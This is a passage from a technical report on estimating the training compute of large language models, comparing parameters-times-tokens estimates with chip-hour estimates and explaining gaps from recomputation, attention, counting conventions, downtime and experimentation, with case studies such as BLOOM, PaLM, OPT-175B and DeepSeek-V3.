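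If the chips discard a layer's activations during the forward pass, they must run that layer forward again from its stored input when the backward pass reaches it. Repeating the whole forward pass this way adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, so the chips execute about 8ND operations for N parameters and D tokens.

Recomputation can increase training time by a slightly larger percentage than it increases arithmetic. Korthikanti and colleagues timed one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model at 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation and 27.2 with it, an increase of 39% instead of the expected 33%. The backward pass took only about one and a half times as long as the forward pass, because it exchanged data between chips while it calculated, so repeating the forward pass added a larger share of the original time. NVIDIA's software documentation page *Activation Recomputation*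 puts the added computation at 30% per layer.

A hardware-based estimate goes wrong when it uses a speed that includes the repeated work. The best-known example is *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), by Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, which describes NVIDIA's widely used training software. They calculate the operations in one training step as

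96 × B × s × L × h² × (1 + s/6h + V/16Lh)

where B is the number of sequences in the batch, s the tokens in each sequence, L the number of layers, h the width and V the size of the vocabulary. A layer has about 12h² parameters, so its forward pass takes about 24h² operations per token. Narayanan and colleagues multiply that by four: one forward pass, the equivalent of two more for the backward pass, and one to rebuild the activations. The result is 96h² per layer, or 8 operations per parameter. The s/6h term is attention, and the last term is the output layer, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score.

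Narayanan and colleagues estimate training time as 8 × tokens × parameters ÷ (chips × speed). For GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s running at 140 TFLOP/s each, they get 34 days. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time gives 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a third more than 6ND gives for the same model and 300 billion tokens.

Google therefore multiplied the Megatron figures by 0.75, or 6 ÷ 8, before comparing them with its own MFU figures. This lowered Megatron's figures from 43–52% of peak to 32–39%.

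Two training setups can also have nearly the same HFU but train at different speeds. Korthikanti and colleagues trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s and reached an MFU of 42.1% with full recomputation and 54.2% with their own method, which recomputes much less. HFU was about 56% with full recomputation and 55% with their method, so the chips were about equally busy, but their method processed the training data 29% faster.

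Their method is selective recomputation. It repeats only the part of attention that takes up a lot of memory and little arithmetic, which for GPT-3 saves 70% of the activation memory. The ratio of executed to required operations is then approximately

1 + s/6h

or about 1.03 for GPT-3, compared with 1.33 for full recomputation. Developers can also repeat some layers and not others, or skip the repetition for some of the data when there is memory to spare. An outsider who learns only that a developer used "activation checkpointing", another name for recomputation, therefore knows that the factor is somewhere between 1 and about 1.33.

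For recent models it is more often near 1. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* tested many setups for Llama models of up to 65 billion parameters on up to 256 A100s, and the fastest ones avoided general recomputation. FlashAttention made this possible by calculating attention in small blocks and recomputing only what that calculation needs. Without FlashAttention, every model larger than 13 billion parameters needed general recomputation to fit in memory. NVIDIA's Llama 3 recipe turns recomputation off by default, according to its *Activation Recompute* documentation, though Meta may have used other settings.

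The amount of recomputation can also change between training stages of a single model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, pretraining needed no recomputation, but reinforcement learning on long texts used full recomputation. Applying a single factor to all of Beam's chip-hours would be wrong for one stage or the other.

Some developers publish a total that already includes the repeated operations. *CroissantLLM* (2024), a paper on a French–English model, reports 99,648 A100-hours at an average of about 120 TFLOP/s "with activation checkpointing", and a total of 4.30 × 10²² FLOP. That total is the hours multiplied by the speed. If the speed counts repeated operations, as Megatron's formula does, the total isn't comparable with 6ND figures for other models. Dividing it by 6 and by the model's 3 trillion tokens would then overestimate the number of parameters.

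### BLOOM: a gap of 51%

BLOOM is a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model that BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained on a French public supercomputer. It is a good test because the published record includes chip-hours, speed, dimensions and time per step.

*BLOOM* (2022) gives 1,082,990 compute hours on A100s. BigScience's own page gives a training speed of about 150 TFLOP/s, and the paper reports 156 for the fastest setup. Together the hours and the usual speed give

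1,082,990 × 3,600 × 150 × 10¹² ≈ 5.85 × 10²³ FLOP

The model has 176.2 billion parameters and processed 366 billion tokens, so the architecture-based estimate, 6ND, is 3.87 × 10²³ FLOP. The hardware-based estimate is 1.51 times as large.

The published 150 TFLOP/s almost certainly includes full recomputation, because it matches the time per step only if recomputation is counted. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, the planning paper for BLOOM, lists the chosen design at 150 TFLOP/s and 105 seconds per step. BLOOM's batches held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Megatron's formula, which counts the repeated forward pass, gives 6.0 × 10¹⁸ operations for such a batch. Dividing that by 384 chips and 105 seconds gives 149 TFLOP/s per chip, compared with 113 if the repeated forward pass is left out.

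With that settled, most of the gap can be built up from 6ND:

| What the total includes | FLOP | Ratio to 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 3.87 × 10²³ | 1.00 |
| + attention | 3.96 × 10²³ | 1.02 |
| + full recomputation | 5.25 × 10²³ | 1.36 |
| Reported hours at 150 TFLOP/s | 5.85 × 10²³ | 1.51 |

Recomputation explains about 65% of the gap and attention about 5%. No operation in the formula accounts for the remaining 30%, which is 0.59 × 10²³ FLOP.

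At 150 TFLOP/s, the chips would have needed about 973,000 chip-hours to execute everything in the third row. BLOOM's reported total is 110,000 chip-hours higher, which is 12 days on all 384 chips. Hardware failures don't seem to account for all of that time. *BLOOM* reports one or two GPU failures a week, with a copy of the model saved every three hours, so repeated steps over three and a half months would add up to less than four days even if every failure came just before a save. The paper also mentions stoppages of 5–10 hours caused by a software bug and a lack of disk space.

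The spare chips may be a better candidate. BigScience kept four extra machines in reserve, which the model card on Hugging Face lists as 32 more A100s. If the reported hours cover only the 384 working chips, the run lasted 117 days, or 3.9 months. If they cover all 416, it lasted 108 days, or just under 3.6 months, which fits the paper's "about 3.5 months" better. In that case, the working chips used about 1,000,000 hours, and only three days are left for failures, stoppages and slow steps. This is a guess from the arithmetic. The budget in the planning paper excludes the spares, and the final total may too.

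The planning paper also has a conversion that gives about the right total but attributes too much of the gap to recomputation. It assumes 100 TFLOP/s of model operations and equates this with roughly 150 TFLOP/s on the hardware. Multiplying the reported hours by 100 TFLOP/s gives 3.90 × 10²³ FLOP, within 1% of 6ND. But subtracting full recomputation from 150 TFLOP/s leaves about 112, not 100. The total is close only because the paper's rounding happens to roughly offset the 110,000 unexplained hours.

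BLOOM also shows that using a published speed can make an estimate worse. An estimate based only on the hours, the chip type and the default assumption of 30% utilization gives 3.65 × 10²³ FLOP, 6% below 6ND. The 6ND figure implies 32% utilization, so using the speed BigScience measured and published on its page, 48% of peak, would overestimate the compute by half.

### Attention

In each layer, attention compares the current token with every token in the sequence. One comparison multiplies two lists of h numbers together and adds up the products, which takes 2h operations. The layer then combines information from all s tokens, each with its own weighting, at a cost of another 2h operations per token. That makes 4sh operations in the forward pass. The backward pass costs twice as much, so the total for one token in one layer is 12sh, and for the whole model it is

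12 × L × h × s

The 6N formula omits all of these multiplications because both lists in each one come from the text being processed, not from the model's parameters.

For an ordinary dense model, N is about 12Lh², so dividing the attention term by 6N gives s/(6h), the same expression as in the Megatron formula. Attention therefore makes up a larger share of the compute when sequences are long and the model is narrow.

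A language model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so it doesn't need comparisons with later tokens. Leaving them out is called causal masking, and it halves the attention term, because on average only half the sequence comes before a token. Whether chips skip these comparisons depends on the software. If they compute every comparison and then discard half, the hardware has still executed the discarded operations.

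| Model | Sequence length | 6N per token | Attention per token | Share of 6N, whole grid | Share of 6N, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2,048 | 1,050 GFLOP | 29 GFLOP | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| BLOOM | 2,048 | 1,057 GFLOP | 25 GFLOP | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 | 2,430 GFLOP | 203 GFLOP | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| Model shaped like Llama 3 8B | 8,192 | 45 GFLOP | 13 GFLOP | 29% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 131,072 | 2,430 GFLOP | 3,247 GFLOP | 134% | 67% |

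(One GFLOP is a billion operations. The attention column counts the whole grid. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384.)

For GPT-3 and BLOOM, attention uses too little compute to matter much. At a sequence length of 131,072 tokens, it uses more compute than everything that 6ND counts. Meta used sequences that long only in a late stage of Llama 3.1's training, so the average for the whole run is much closer to the value in the 8,192-token row.

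Attention might explain about half of Llama 3.1 405B's extra hours from the previous section. At Meta's 400 TFLOP/s per chip, 6ND operations would take 26.3 million H100-hours, but Meta reports 30.84 million. If the 400 TFLOP/s includes operations for the whole attention grid, training on the same tokens would take 28.5 million hours, leaving about 2.3 million unexplained.

The small model in the table comes from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training in a 4-bit format. The model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the same as Llama 3 8B, and its count of 57.9 GFLOP per token includes attention. Using that count for Llama 3 8B would raise its implied utilization from 15.6% to about 19%, or to 17% with causal masking. Leaving out attention therefore explains part of Llama 3 8B's unusually low utilization, but including it would not bring the figure near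 the others.

#### One run, several utilizations

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report its training speed on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. For the same run, they report an MFU of 43.7% when they count the whole attention grid and 38.9% when they count only the part left after causal masking. They say the first count follows Megatron's method and the second follows FlashAttention's.

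Their data also allow a calculation that leaves out attention operations. The chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 tokens per second each. Multiplying by 6 × 37 billion FLOP per token gives 342 TFLOP/s per chip.

| What counts as useful work | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and the whole attention grid | 432 | 43.7% | 21.8% |
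| Active parameters and causal attention | 385 | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| Active parameters only (6N) | 342 | 34.6% | 17.3% |

The chips did the same thing in all six cases. An outsider who multiplied chip-hours by peak speed and the 43.7% figure would get an estimate 1.26 times 6ND, before allowing for any lost time or repeated work.

Attention's share of the operations is surprisingly large here for sequences of only 4,096 tokens. The difference between the two MFU figures implies that the whole attention grid adds about 28% to the other operations, ten times its share in GPT-3. This is because a mixture-of-experts model skips most of its parameters for each token, which shrinks 6N, but still runs every token through attention in every layer. The expression s/6h doesn't apply to such models, because they have far fewer active parameters than a dense model with the same number of layers and the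 same width.

Zhao and colleagues also list DeepSeek-V3's training compute as about 250 GFLOP per token. At 1,540 tokens per second that comes to 385 TFLOP/s, so the figure must be the causal count. Their figures for other models are harder to interpret. For Qwen-72B, a dense model from Alibaba, they list 394 GFLOP per token. That is 5.5 operations per parameter, which is less than 6N even before attention is added.

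Beam is also a mixture-of-experts model, but its developers found that attention made up only about 2% of the operations in pretraining, and left it out of their MFU calculation. A training sequence often contains several unrelated documents, and they used document-level masking, which lets a token attend only to earlier tokens in its own document. The attention term therefore depends on the length of the documents rather than the length of the sequence.

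Leaving attention out matters more as sequences get longer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% for steady pretraining, 13.7% for a later stage with 32,000-token sequences and 7.7% for one with 512,000-token sequences. Some of that fall may be a real loss of efficiency. But the chips spend more of their time on attention as sequences grow, and these percentages exclude that work, so MFU would fall even if the chips stayed just as busy.

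*CCL-Bench 1.0* and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* add the whole-grid term to their count. If only one of two papers adds this term, their reported MFU for the same run can differ by more than a quarter, even when both exclude recomputation.

### Counting conventions

#### Parameters

Using total instead of active parameters is the largest mistake in this group and the easiest to catch. For DeepSeek-V3, it would make the 6ND estimate 18 times too large. Each chip would then appear to run at about 6,200 TFLOP/s, more than six times its 16-bit peak.

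A model usually has two embedding tables. The input table needs only a lookup, but the model multiplies its final list of numbers by the output table to score each possible next token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore counts the output table and leaves out the input one. *CCL-Bench 1.0* subtracts the "embedding parameters" without specifying which table they belong to.

BLOOM uses the same table to embed input tokens and to compute output scores. Subtracting the table as an embedding would therefore leave out the output multiplication, which the chips do perform. In the full-size model, the table has 3.6 billion parameters according to the model card, so the error would be 2%. In the smallest BLOOM, which has 559 million parameters and the same vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, the table makes up 46% of the model, and leaving it out would cut 6ND almost in half.

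#### Operations

The estimate 6ND becomes 3ND if a multiplication and an addition are counted together as one operation instead of two. Narayanan and colleagues state that they count two, but many papers don't specify. Counted separately, these operations should come to about two per parameter for each token in a forward pass, so a paper that reports a forward count per token close to the parameter count probably counts each pair as one.

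The same check works on a full training count. DeepSeek-V3's 250 GFLOP per token is 6.8 operations per active parameter, which is what 6N plus some operations for attention should give. A figure of about 3.4 would suggest that each multiply-add was counted as one operation instead of two.

#### Peak speed

The choice between an 8-bit and a 16-bit peak, which could halve Llama 3.1 405B's implied utilization, also affects estimates based on published MFU figures. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in an 8-bit format but measured its 38.9% MFU against the 16-bit peak, so multiplying that figure by the 8-bit peak would double the hardware-based estimate.

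*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* also measures its 4-bit training runs against the 16-bit peak, and explains that the result describes effective training speed, not how busy the 4-bit circuits were. Because those circuits can exceed the 16-bit peak, an MFU calculated this way could in principle pass 100%, so a reported 90% isn't necessarily a mistake.

Using the speeds on specification sheets can introduce another factor-of-two error. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip some multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern. NVIDIA often advertises the speed with this feature, called sparsity, but ordinary training doesn't use it. For a system of 72 GB200 chips, NVIDIA lists 360,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, which is 5,000 TFLOP/s per chip with sparsity and 2,500 without it. Measured against the sparsity figure, a run at 40% of the usable peak would appear to reach only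 20%.

### Which causes are largest?

The table ranks the causes by the largest error each could produce in a realistic comparison for large models. Embeddings would rank higher for small models, because they can make up almost half of the parameters.

| Cause | Which figure it changes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Total instead of active parameters | 6ND | 18 times for DeepSeek-V3 |
| An 8-bit peak with a 16-bit utilization | Hardware-based estimate | 2 times |
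| A sparse peak with a dense utilization | Hardware-based estimate | 2 times |
| A multiplication and addition counted as one | Whichever figure uses that count | 2 times |
| Full recomputation | Hardware-based estimate, if the speed includes it | 1.33 times |
| Attention, up to 8,192 tokens | Hardware-based estimate, if the speed includes it | 1.01 to 1.3 times |
| Embeddings | 6ND | About 1.02 times for BLOOM, almost 2 for its smallest version |

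Very long sequences would move attention above recomputation, but developers have usually kept them to a small part of training.

The conventions at the top of the table are mistakes or mismatches, and they tend to make the two estimates differ by a recognizable factor. If a hardware-based estimate is almost exactly twice 6ND, the first things to check are the peak speed and the definition of an operation. Recomputation and attention involve operations the hardware actually performs, and they produce less regular ratios because developers can repeat any part of the forward pass and train on sequences of any length.

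These extra operations can explain only a limited gap between the two estimates. For a large dense model with sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, full recomputation and the whole attention grid raise the executed operations to at most about 1.45 times 6ND. For a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3, where attention makes up a larger share of the operations, the limit is about 1.7. BLOOM's limit is 1.36, but its hardware-based estimate was 1.51 times 6ND, so some of its chip-hours must have gone to something other than processing those 366 billion tokens at the reported speed.

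## How much comes from downtime, restarts and other runs?

In every long run, metered chip-hours keep adding up while the chips aren't training, and BLOOM's leftover chip-hours are a small example. Developers usually measure utilization only during training, so it can't be applied to all the metered hours. If a cluster runs at 45% utilization for 16 hours and is then down for 8 hours awaiting a repair, its average for the day is 30%. Multiplying all 24 hours by 45% gives one and a half times the true total.

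Waiting takes up so much chip time because the chips exchange results at every training step, so when one fails, the others have to stop too. Lablup's report *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200s, and larger clusters fail far more often.

### PaLM: a third of the work is missing

Google introduced MFU with PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model. Lennart Heim, a co-author of Epoch AI's guide, quotes the PaLM paper on the hardware used: 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours, "including some downtime and repeated steps". That comes to 8,404,992 chip-hours. At the TPU v4's 16-bit peak of 275 TFLOP/s, the chips would have executed 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

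Google published two utilization figures for PaLM. The MFU is 46%, according to Google's benchmarking page, and the HFU is 57.8%, according to Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. With 780 billion training tokens, the estimates are:

| Estimate | FLOP | Ratio to 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 1.00 |
| All chip-hours at 46% MFU | 3.83 × 10²⁴ | 1.51 |
| All chip-hours at 57.8% HFU | 4.81 × 10²⁴ | 1.90 |

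The difference between the last two rows comes mostly from recomputation, which only HFU includes. Neither recomputation nor attention explains the difference between the first two rows. Attention added less than 3% even for GPT-3, and its share shrinks as models get wider.

The implied utilization is 30.4%, about two-thirds of the measured 46%. The gap is equivalent to 2.9 million chip-hours, or 19 days on all 6,144 chips. Training may have been less efficient during the two weeks on half the chips, but those weeks account for only 12% of the chip-hours. Even if they had produced nothing, the other hours at 46% would give 1.33 times 6ND. Most of the loss therefore has to come from the main part of the run, either from downtime and repeated steps or because the chips didn't sustain 46% throughout.

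A figure like 46% is more useful for comparing systems than for estimating total compute. Google published it alongside benchmarks in which other models reached 44–56% on synthetic data, in tests that ended well before training was complete. Short tests like these measure how fast a system can train, but they miss most of the problems that arise in a two-month run.

### OPT-175B: two months for 34 days of work

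Meta's OPT-175B lost a larger share of its training time than PaLM did, and its developers documented the reasons more fully. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they trained it on 992 A100s at up to 147 TFLOP/s per chip. The project's final update gives a total of 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP.

The token count is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens, but their training schedule covers 300 billion, so the model must have seen much of the text more than once. Each count gives a different set of estimates:

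| Formula | 180 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 1.89 × 10²³ | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| 8ND, with full recomputation | 2.52 × 10²³ | 4.20 × 10²³ |
| Megatron's formula, with recomputation and attention | 2.58 × 10²³ | 4.30 × 10²³ |

Using the corpus size for D would make 6ND 40% too low. With 300 billion tokens, Megatron's formula matches Meta's total of 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP to three digits. This confirms the token count, and it also means that Meta almost certainly calculated the total from the architecture, which would give the same figure however long the run took.

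At 147 TFLOP/s per chip, that much work takes about 812,000 GPU-hours, which is 34 days on 992 chips. The Llama 1 paper used the same 34 days for its OPT-175B figure. But the training log runs from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, which is 63 days counting the first and last days. Susan Zhang has given the length as 56 days, and it isn't clear why the two differ by a week.

On 992 chips, the team therefore spent 54–61% of the elapsed time training. If the total refers to the 1,024 chips the team had reserved, the range is 52–59%. Both ranges assume that the chips always ran at 147 TFLOP/s, which Zhang and colleagues give as a maximum. If the chips averaged 130 TFLOP/s, they would have been training for 69% of the 56 days, and slow running would account for more of the loss.

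The table of seven models used 34 days, which implies a utilization of 34.6%. Over 56 days the implied utilization is 21%, and over 63 days it is 19%.

Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts caused by hardware failures and estimate 70 or more automatic ones. For a manual restart, they paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. If 105 restarts had caused all the lost time, each would account for five to seven hours on average. That seems too long for an automatic restart, so other things probably contributed.

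One reason the two estimates differ is that the training itself was unstable. Several times the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, began to rise instead of falling. The team then went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and resumed training from there, discarding the steps in between. They also tried a simpler method of updating the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back. The chips were busy during those steps, so a hardware log would record them as training, but D includes only the tokens on the path to the final model.

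#### Why the 30% default does better

For both models, an outsider would have done better to ignore the published utilization.

| Utilization assumed over all chip-hours | PaLM, ratio to 6ND | OPT-175B over 56 days, ratio to 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's hardware speed (57.8% and 47%) | 1.90 | 2.24 |
| Developer's MFU (46%) | 1.51 | not published |
| Default of 30% | 0.99 | 1.43 |

The developer's utilization figure describes the chips in good conditions, so it needs two reductions to describe the whole run. For OPT-175B, removing recomputation and attention lowers it from 47% to about 34%, and allowing for lost time lowers it further to 21%. A default of 30% is closer to the truth than the developer's figure because it is lower, even though it isn't based on data from either model.

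Its near-perfect match for PaLM is partly luck. When a developer publishes both a speed and the share of time spent training, multiplying the two should be more accurate than using any default.

### What a restart costs

Several developers now publish that share, under different names. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting how long pretraining will take, uses the ratio of effective training time to total time. It groups the losses into starting up, recovering from failures and saving checkpoints. Roughly,

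lost time = first start-up + failures × (repair time + time since the last checkpoint) + checkpoints × time to save one

Saving checkpoints more often means fewer repeated steps after a crash but more pauses. To balance the two, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, saved one every 250 steps when training Switzerland's Apertus 70B. At the speed and batch size they report for 4,096 chips, 250 steps take about 24 minutes. On average, a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints, so a typical crash would have lost about 12 minutes of work. They give the average time between failures as a few hours. If it was four hours, repeated steps alone took about 5% of the time.

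Jobs that use more chips take longer to start. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of start-up delays on one company's cluster, found that jobs on more than 100 GPUs typically took 6–7 minutes to begin training, and sometimes 15 or more. A job may not reach full speed as soon as it begins training, and the best evidence on what happens after that point comes from Beam.

#### Beam

Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300s in 21.9 days and recovered from 103 interruptions. The median time from a failure to the next training step was 9.7 minutes. After that, the chips took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal MFU and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it got there. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts the total time for a typical restart at about an hour.

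This slow climb explains the gap between Beam's two MFU figures, 21% and 18%. Neither figure includes time when no useful step was running. To account for that time, Reflection measured Beam's goodput, which was 77.0%. Goodput is the share of elapsed time spent on steps that contributed to the final model. It combines two terms of the identity for implied utilization, the share of time spent running steps and the share of steps kept.

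| What the utilization covers | Value |
|---|---|
| Steady running | 21% |
| All executed steps, including the climb after restarts | 18% |
| All 21.9 days, as 18% × 77.0% | 13.9% |
| All 21.9 days, from 6ND and the chip-hours | 12.8% |

The last row uses 23.4 billion active parameters, 23.8 trillion tokens and Reflection's stated peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. It should equal the row above and is within 8% of it. Rounding of the 18% figure could explain about a third of the difference.

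Beam also shows that the default utilization of 30% can give a poor estimate. With that default, Beam's chip-hours give 2.35 times 6ND, compared with 1.64 times using the steady MFU. The default worked for PaLM because a high MFU happened to offset a large loss of chip-hours. Beam had a similar loss but less than half the MFU.

About 5 of the 21.9 days produced no lasting progress. The cluster spent 1.7 of those days on other work. The remaining 3.3 days average 47 minutes per recovery, far more than the median of 9.7 minutes to the next step. Repeated steps must account for some of the difference, and a few very slow recoveries may account for more, since they would barely affect the median.

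Reflection then fixed many of the problems together when it relaunched the run for its final 20% of steps, with better fault detection, retuned alerts and a different checkpoint schedule. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. Those steps took 3.4 days, and at that pace the whole run would have taken 17 days instead of 21.9. The implied utilization was about 12% before the relaunch and 16% after it, for the same model on the same number of chips. An outsider who saw that difference between two models might easily attribute it to their architecture.

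#### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned for maintenance and updates. Meta reports that the chips still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, so the average interruption took up no more than about 17 minutes. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work, whereas the OPT-175B team restarted by hand at least 35 times.

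With that 90%, lost time could account for all of the 2.3 million H100-hours that attention didn't explain. They are 7.5% of the reported total, within the 10% that Meta's statement allows. This doesn't prove that lost time is the cause, because the comparison assumes an average of 400 TFLOP/s per chip, while Meta reports speeds from 380 to 430 for its different setups. The 54 days also cover at most about two-thirds of the reported hours.

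#### Apertus

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report about 6 million GPU-hours for the main run of Apertus 70B and say that this is an underestimate, because it doesn't count loading the model, early performance problems, failures or downtime. The figure is close to the 5.8 million GPU-hours needed to process 15 trillion tokens at the training speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU, with no lost time.

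They also estimate that someone with a working setup could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, almost 50% more.

The GPUs in Apertus's GH200 chips have the same 16-bit peak as the H100, so the implied utilization is 29% for the 6 million hours and 20% for the 90 days. Both GPU-hour totals are reasonable but measure different things, and a table of models could list either one under "GPU-hours". The 90 days are a projection for a repeat of the run. The actual training took several months on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs, while engineers dealt with slow file storage, a faulty GPU driver and operating system crashes, so the real total may have been higher than the projection.

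### How much to allow for lost time

Counting only 6N operations per token, both at normal speed and over the full period, makes the five runs comparable.

| Model | Utilization at normal speed | Implied utilization over the full period | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 46% | 30% | 66% |
| Apertus 70B, projected 90 days | 31% | 20% | 65% |
| Beam | 21% | 13% | 61% |
| OPT-175B, 56 to 63 days | 34% | 19–21% | 54–61% |
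| Llama 3.1 405B | 37% | 34.5% | 92% |

For four of the five, lost time and slow running took away between a third and a little under half of the computation the chips would have done at normal speed. A hardware-based estimate that ignored this would be 1.5 to 1.8 times too high. Llama 3.1 405B shows that a large run can lose less, and the last part of Beam's run suggests the same.

The failures themselves are fairly predictable. Dividing the total chip-days by the number of interruptions gives a rough rate for each cluster:

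| Cluster | Chips | Days | Interruptions | Chip-days per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 60 | about 105 | 570 |
| Beam | 6,144 | 20.2 | 103 | 1,200 |
| Lablup | 504 | 55 | 17 | 1,600 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 16,384 | 54 | 466 | 1,900 |

(Beam's 20.2 days exclude the time when the cluster was doing other work.)

The developers didn't all count the same events, so the differences between rows mean little. At one interruption per 2,000 chip-days, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every 29 minutes. Lablup cites a similar estimate of roughly 30 minutes. With restarts as slow as Beam's, such a cluster would hardly ever reach full speed. Developers of the largest models therefore have to recover much faster, and old figures for lost time are a poor guide to new runs.

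Some losses don't appear as downtime because the run continues at a lower speed. For example, a chip that slows down without failing holds back all the others. One study that Lablup cites found that slow workers wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours in a set of language-model training clusters, mainly because the work was unevenly divided. An MFU includes this loss if it is averaged over the whole run, but not if it is measured only over steps that ran well.

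Testing on a small cluster can mislead in the same way. When the team using Lablup's cluster scaled up its training from 16 machines to 60, the reported throughput fell 22%, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second. Applying the utilization from the smaller test to the full run would have overestimated its compute by more than a quarter.

#### Spare chips

As with BLOOM, a developer's total may or may not include the chips it keeps in reserve. The OPT-175B team had 32 more GPUs than it trained on, an extra 3%. Lablup's cluster had three spare machines for the 60 in use, an extra 5%. Beam used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, so the racks held 12.5% more chips than the 6,144 that Reflection lists. The spares ran lower-priority jobs when Beam didn't need them, so counting all of their time toward the model would be misleading. In most cases spares change the estimate less than downtime does, but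 the two effects are cumulative.

### The final run and the whole project

The error can be larger when the chip-hours cover more than one model. Before the final run, developers test their code, compare settings on smaller models and abandon attempts that go badly. A company's records may list this computation together with the final run, but 6ND for the finished model includes none of it.

The OPT-175B team had its 1,024 GPUs for three months, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, course notes based on the team's logbook. That is about 2.2 million GPU-hours, nearly three times the 812,000 that the final model needed at full speed. Downtime, described above, accounts for some of the difference. The team also lost several early runs to a bug in the code that divided the model among chips, and it abandoned one full-scale run before starting the one that succeeded. Idle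 machines cost $2,500 an hour, so the team tried to keep something running at all times. The cluster could therefore have been busy for all three months but spent only part of that time on OPT-175B.

Pythia's total GPU-hours depend heavily on which runs are counted. The 12-billion-parameter model took 72,300 A100-hours, and training one model of each of the eight sizes took 136,070. Biderman and colleagues trained every size twice, once on the original data and once on a version without near-duplicates, which doubles the total to 272,140. If they had also repeated the whole suite, for example to correct a setting, the project would have taken 544,280. Comparing the largest model's 6ND with the last two totals would imply a utilization of 7% or 3%, while the true figure for that model is 25%.

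The GPU-hours that Touvron and colleagues list for the four Llama 1 models total 1.77 million, equivalent to 36 days on 2,048 A100s. They estimate that developing the models occupied 2,048 A100s for about five months, or roughly 7.5 million GPU-hours, which is 4.2 times the listed total. The difference includes experiments, failed attempts and lost time, but outsiders can't separate these using the two totals alone.

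Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) says that experimentation can sometimes take ten times the resources of training the final model. The ratios for Pythia, Llama 1 and OPT-175B are all well below ten, but each model's total may leave out some of the earlier research.

Short experiments also use their chips less efficiently. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) timed seven recommendation models, which are trained in many short jobs. The average job lasted 151.5 minutes, of which only 90 went to training. Startup took 51 minutes, or 34% of the job, including 30 minutes to compile the program for the chips. If each start took the same 51 minutes, a job that ran for 24 hours and restarted three times would spend 204 minutes on startup, or 14% of its time. A project with thousands of short tests could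 therefore use many chip-hours while performing relatively few operations.

Implied utilization can be very low when it is calculated over a whole project. It is about 11% for Llama 1's five months, even counting the 6ND of all four models, and 13% for OPT-175B's three months. But Beam's is also 13%, for a single pretraining run. You can't tell from the percentage alone whether chip-hours cover one run or a whole project, so the developer has to say which hours it counted.

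## What training work does parameters times tokens miss?

A failed experiment uses chip-hours but leaves nothing in the finished model. 6ND also misses some work that does shape the model, because a different model performs it or because it takes more or fewer than 6 operations per parameter per token. For example, a large model may supply the answers that a small one learns from, or a model may train on text it wrote.

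### Model H: ten times 6ND

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a striking gap, although the Commission doesn't point it out. An annex estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models. For six of them, the Commission multiplies 6 by the parameters and tokens. For Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters, it uses the hours on the developer's model card and assumes 50% utilization:

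370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The guidelines give 6.5 × 10²³. The Commission first assumed the 50% figure for Model B, an image generator trained on A100s, and reused it for Model H without basing it on anything about Model H.

Model H is very probably Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in September 2024. The Commission names no models, so this is an inference, but Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 1B*, lists the same hours and chip as Model H: 370,000 hours on 80 GB H100s. Another widely used 1-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have exactly those figures.

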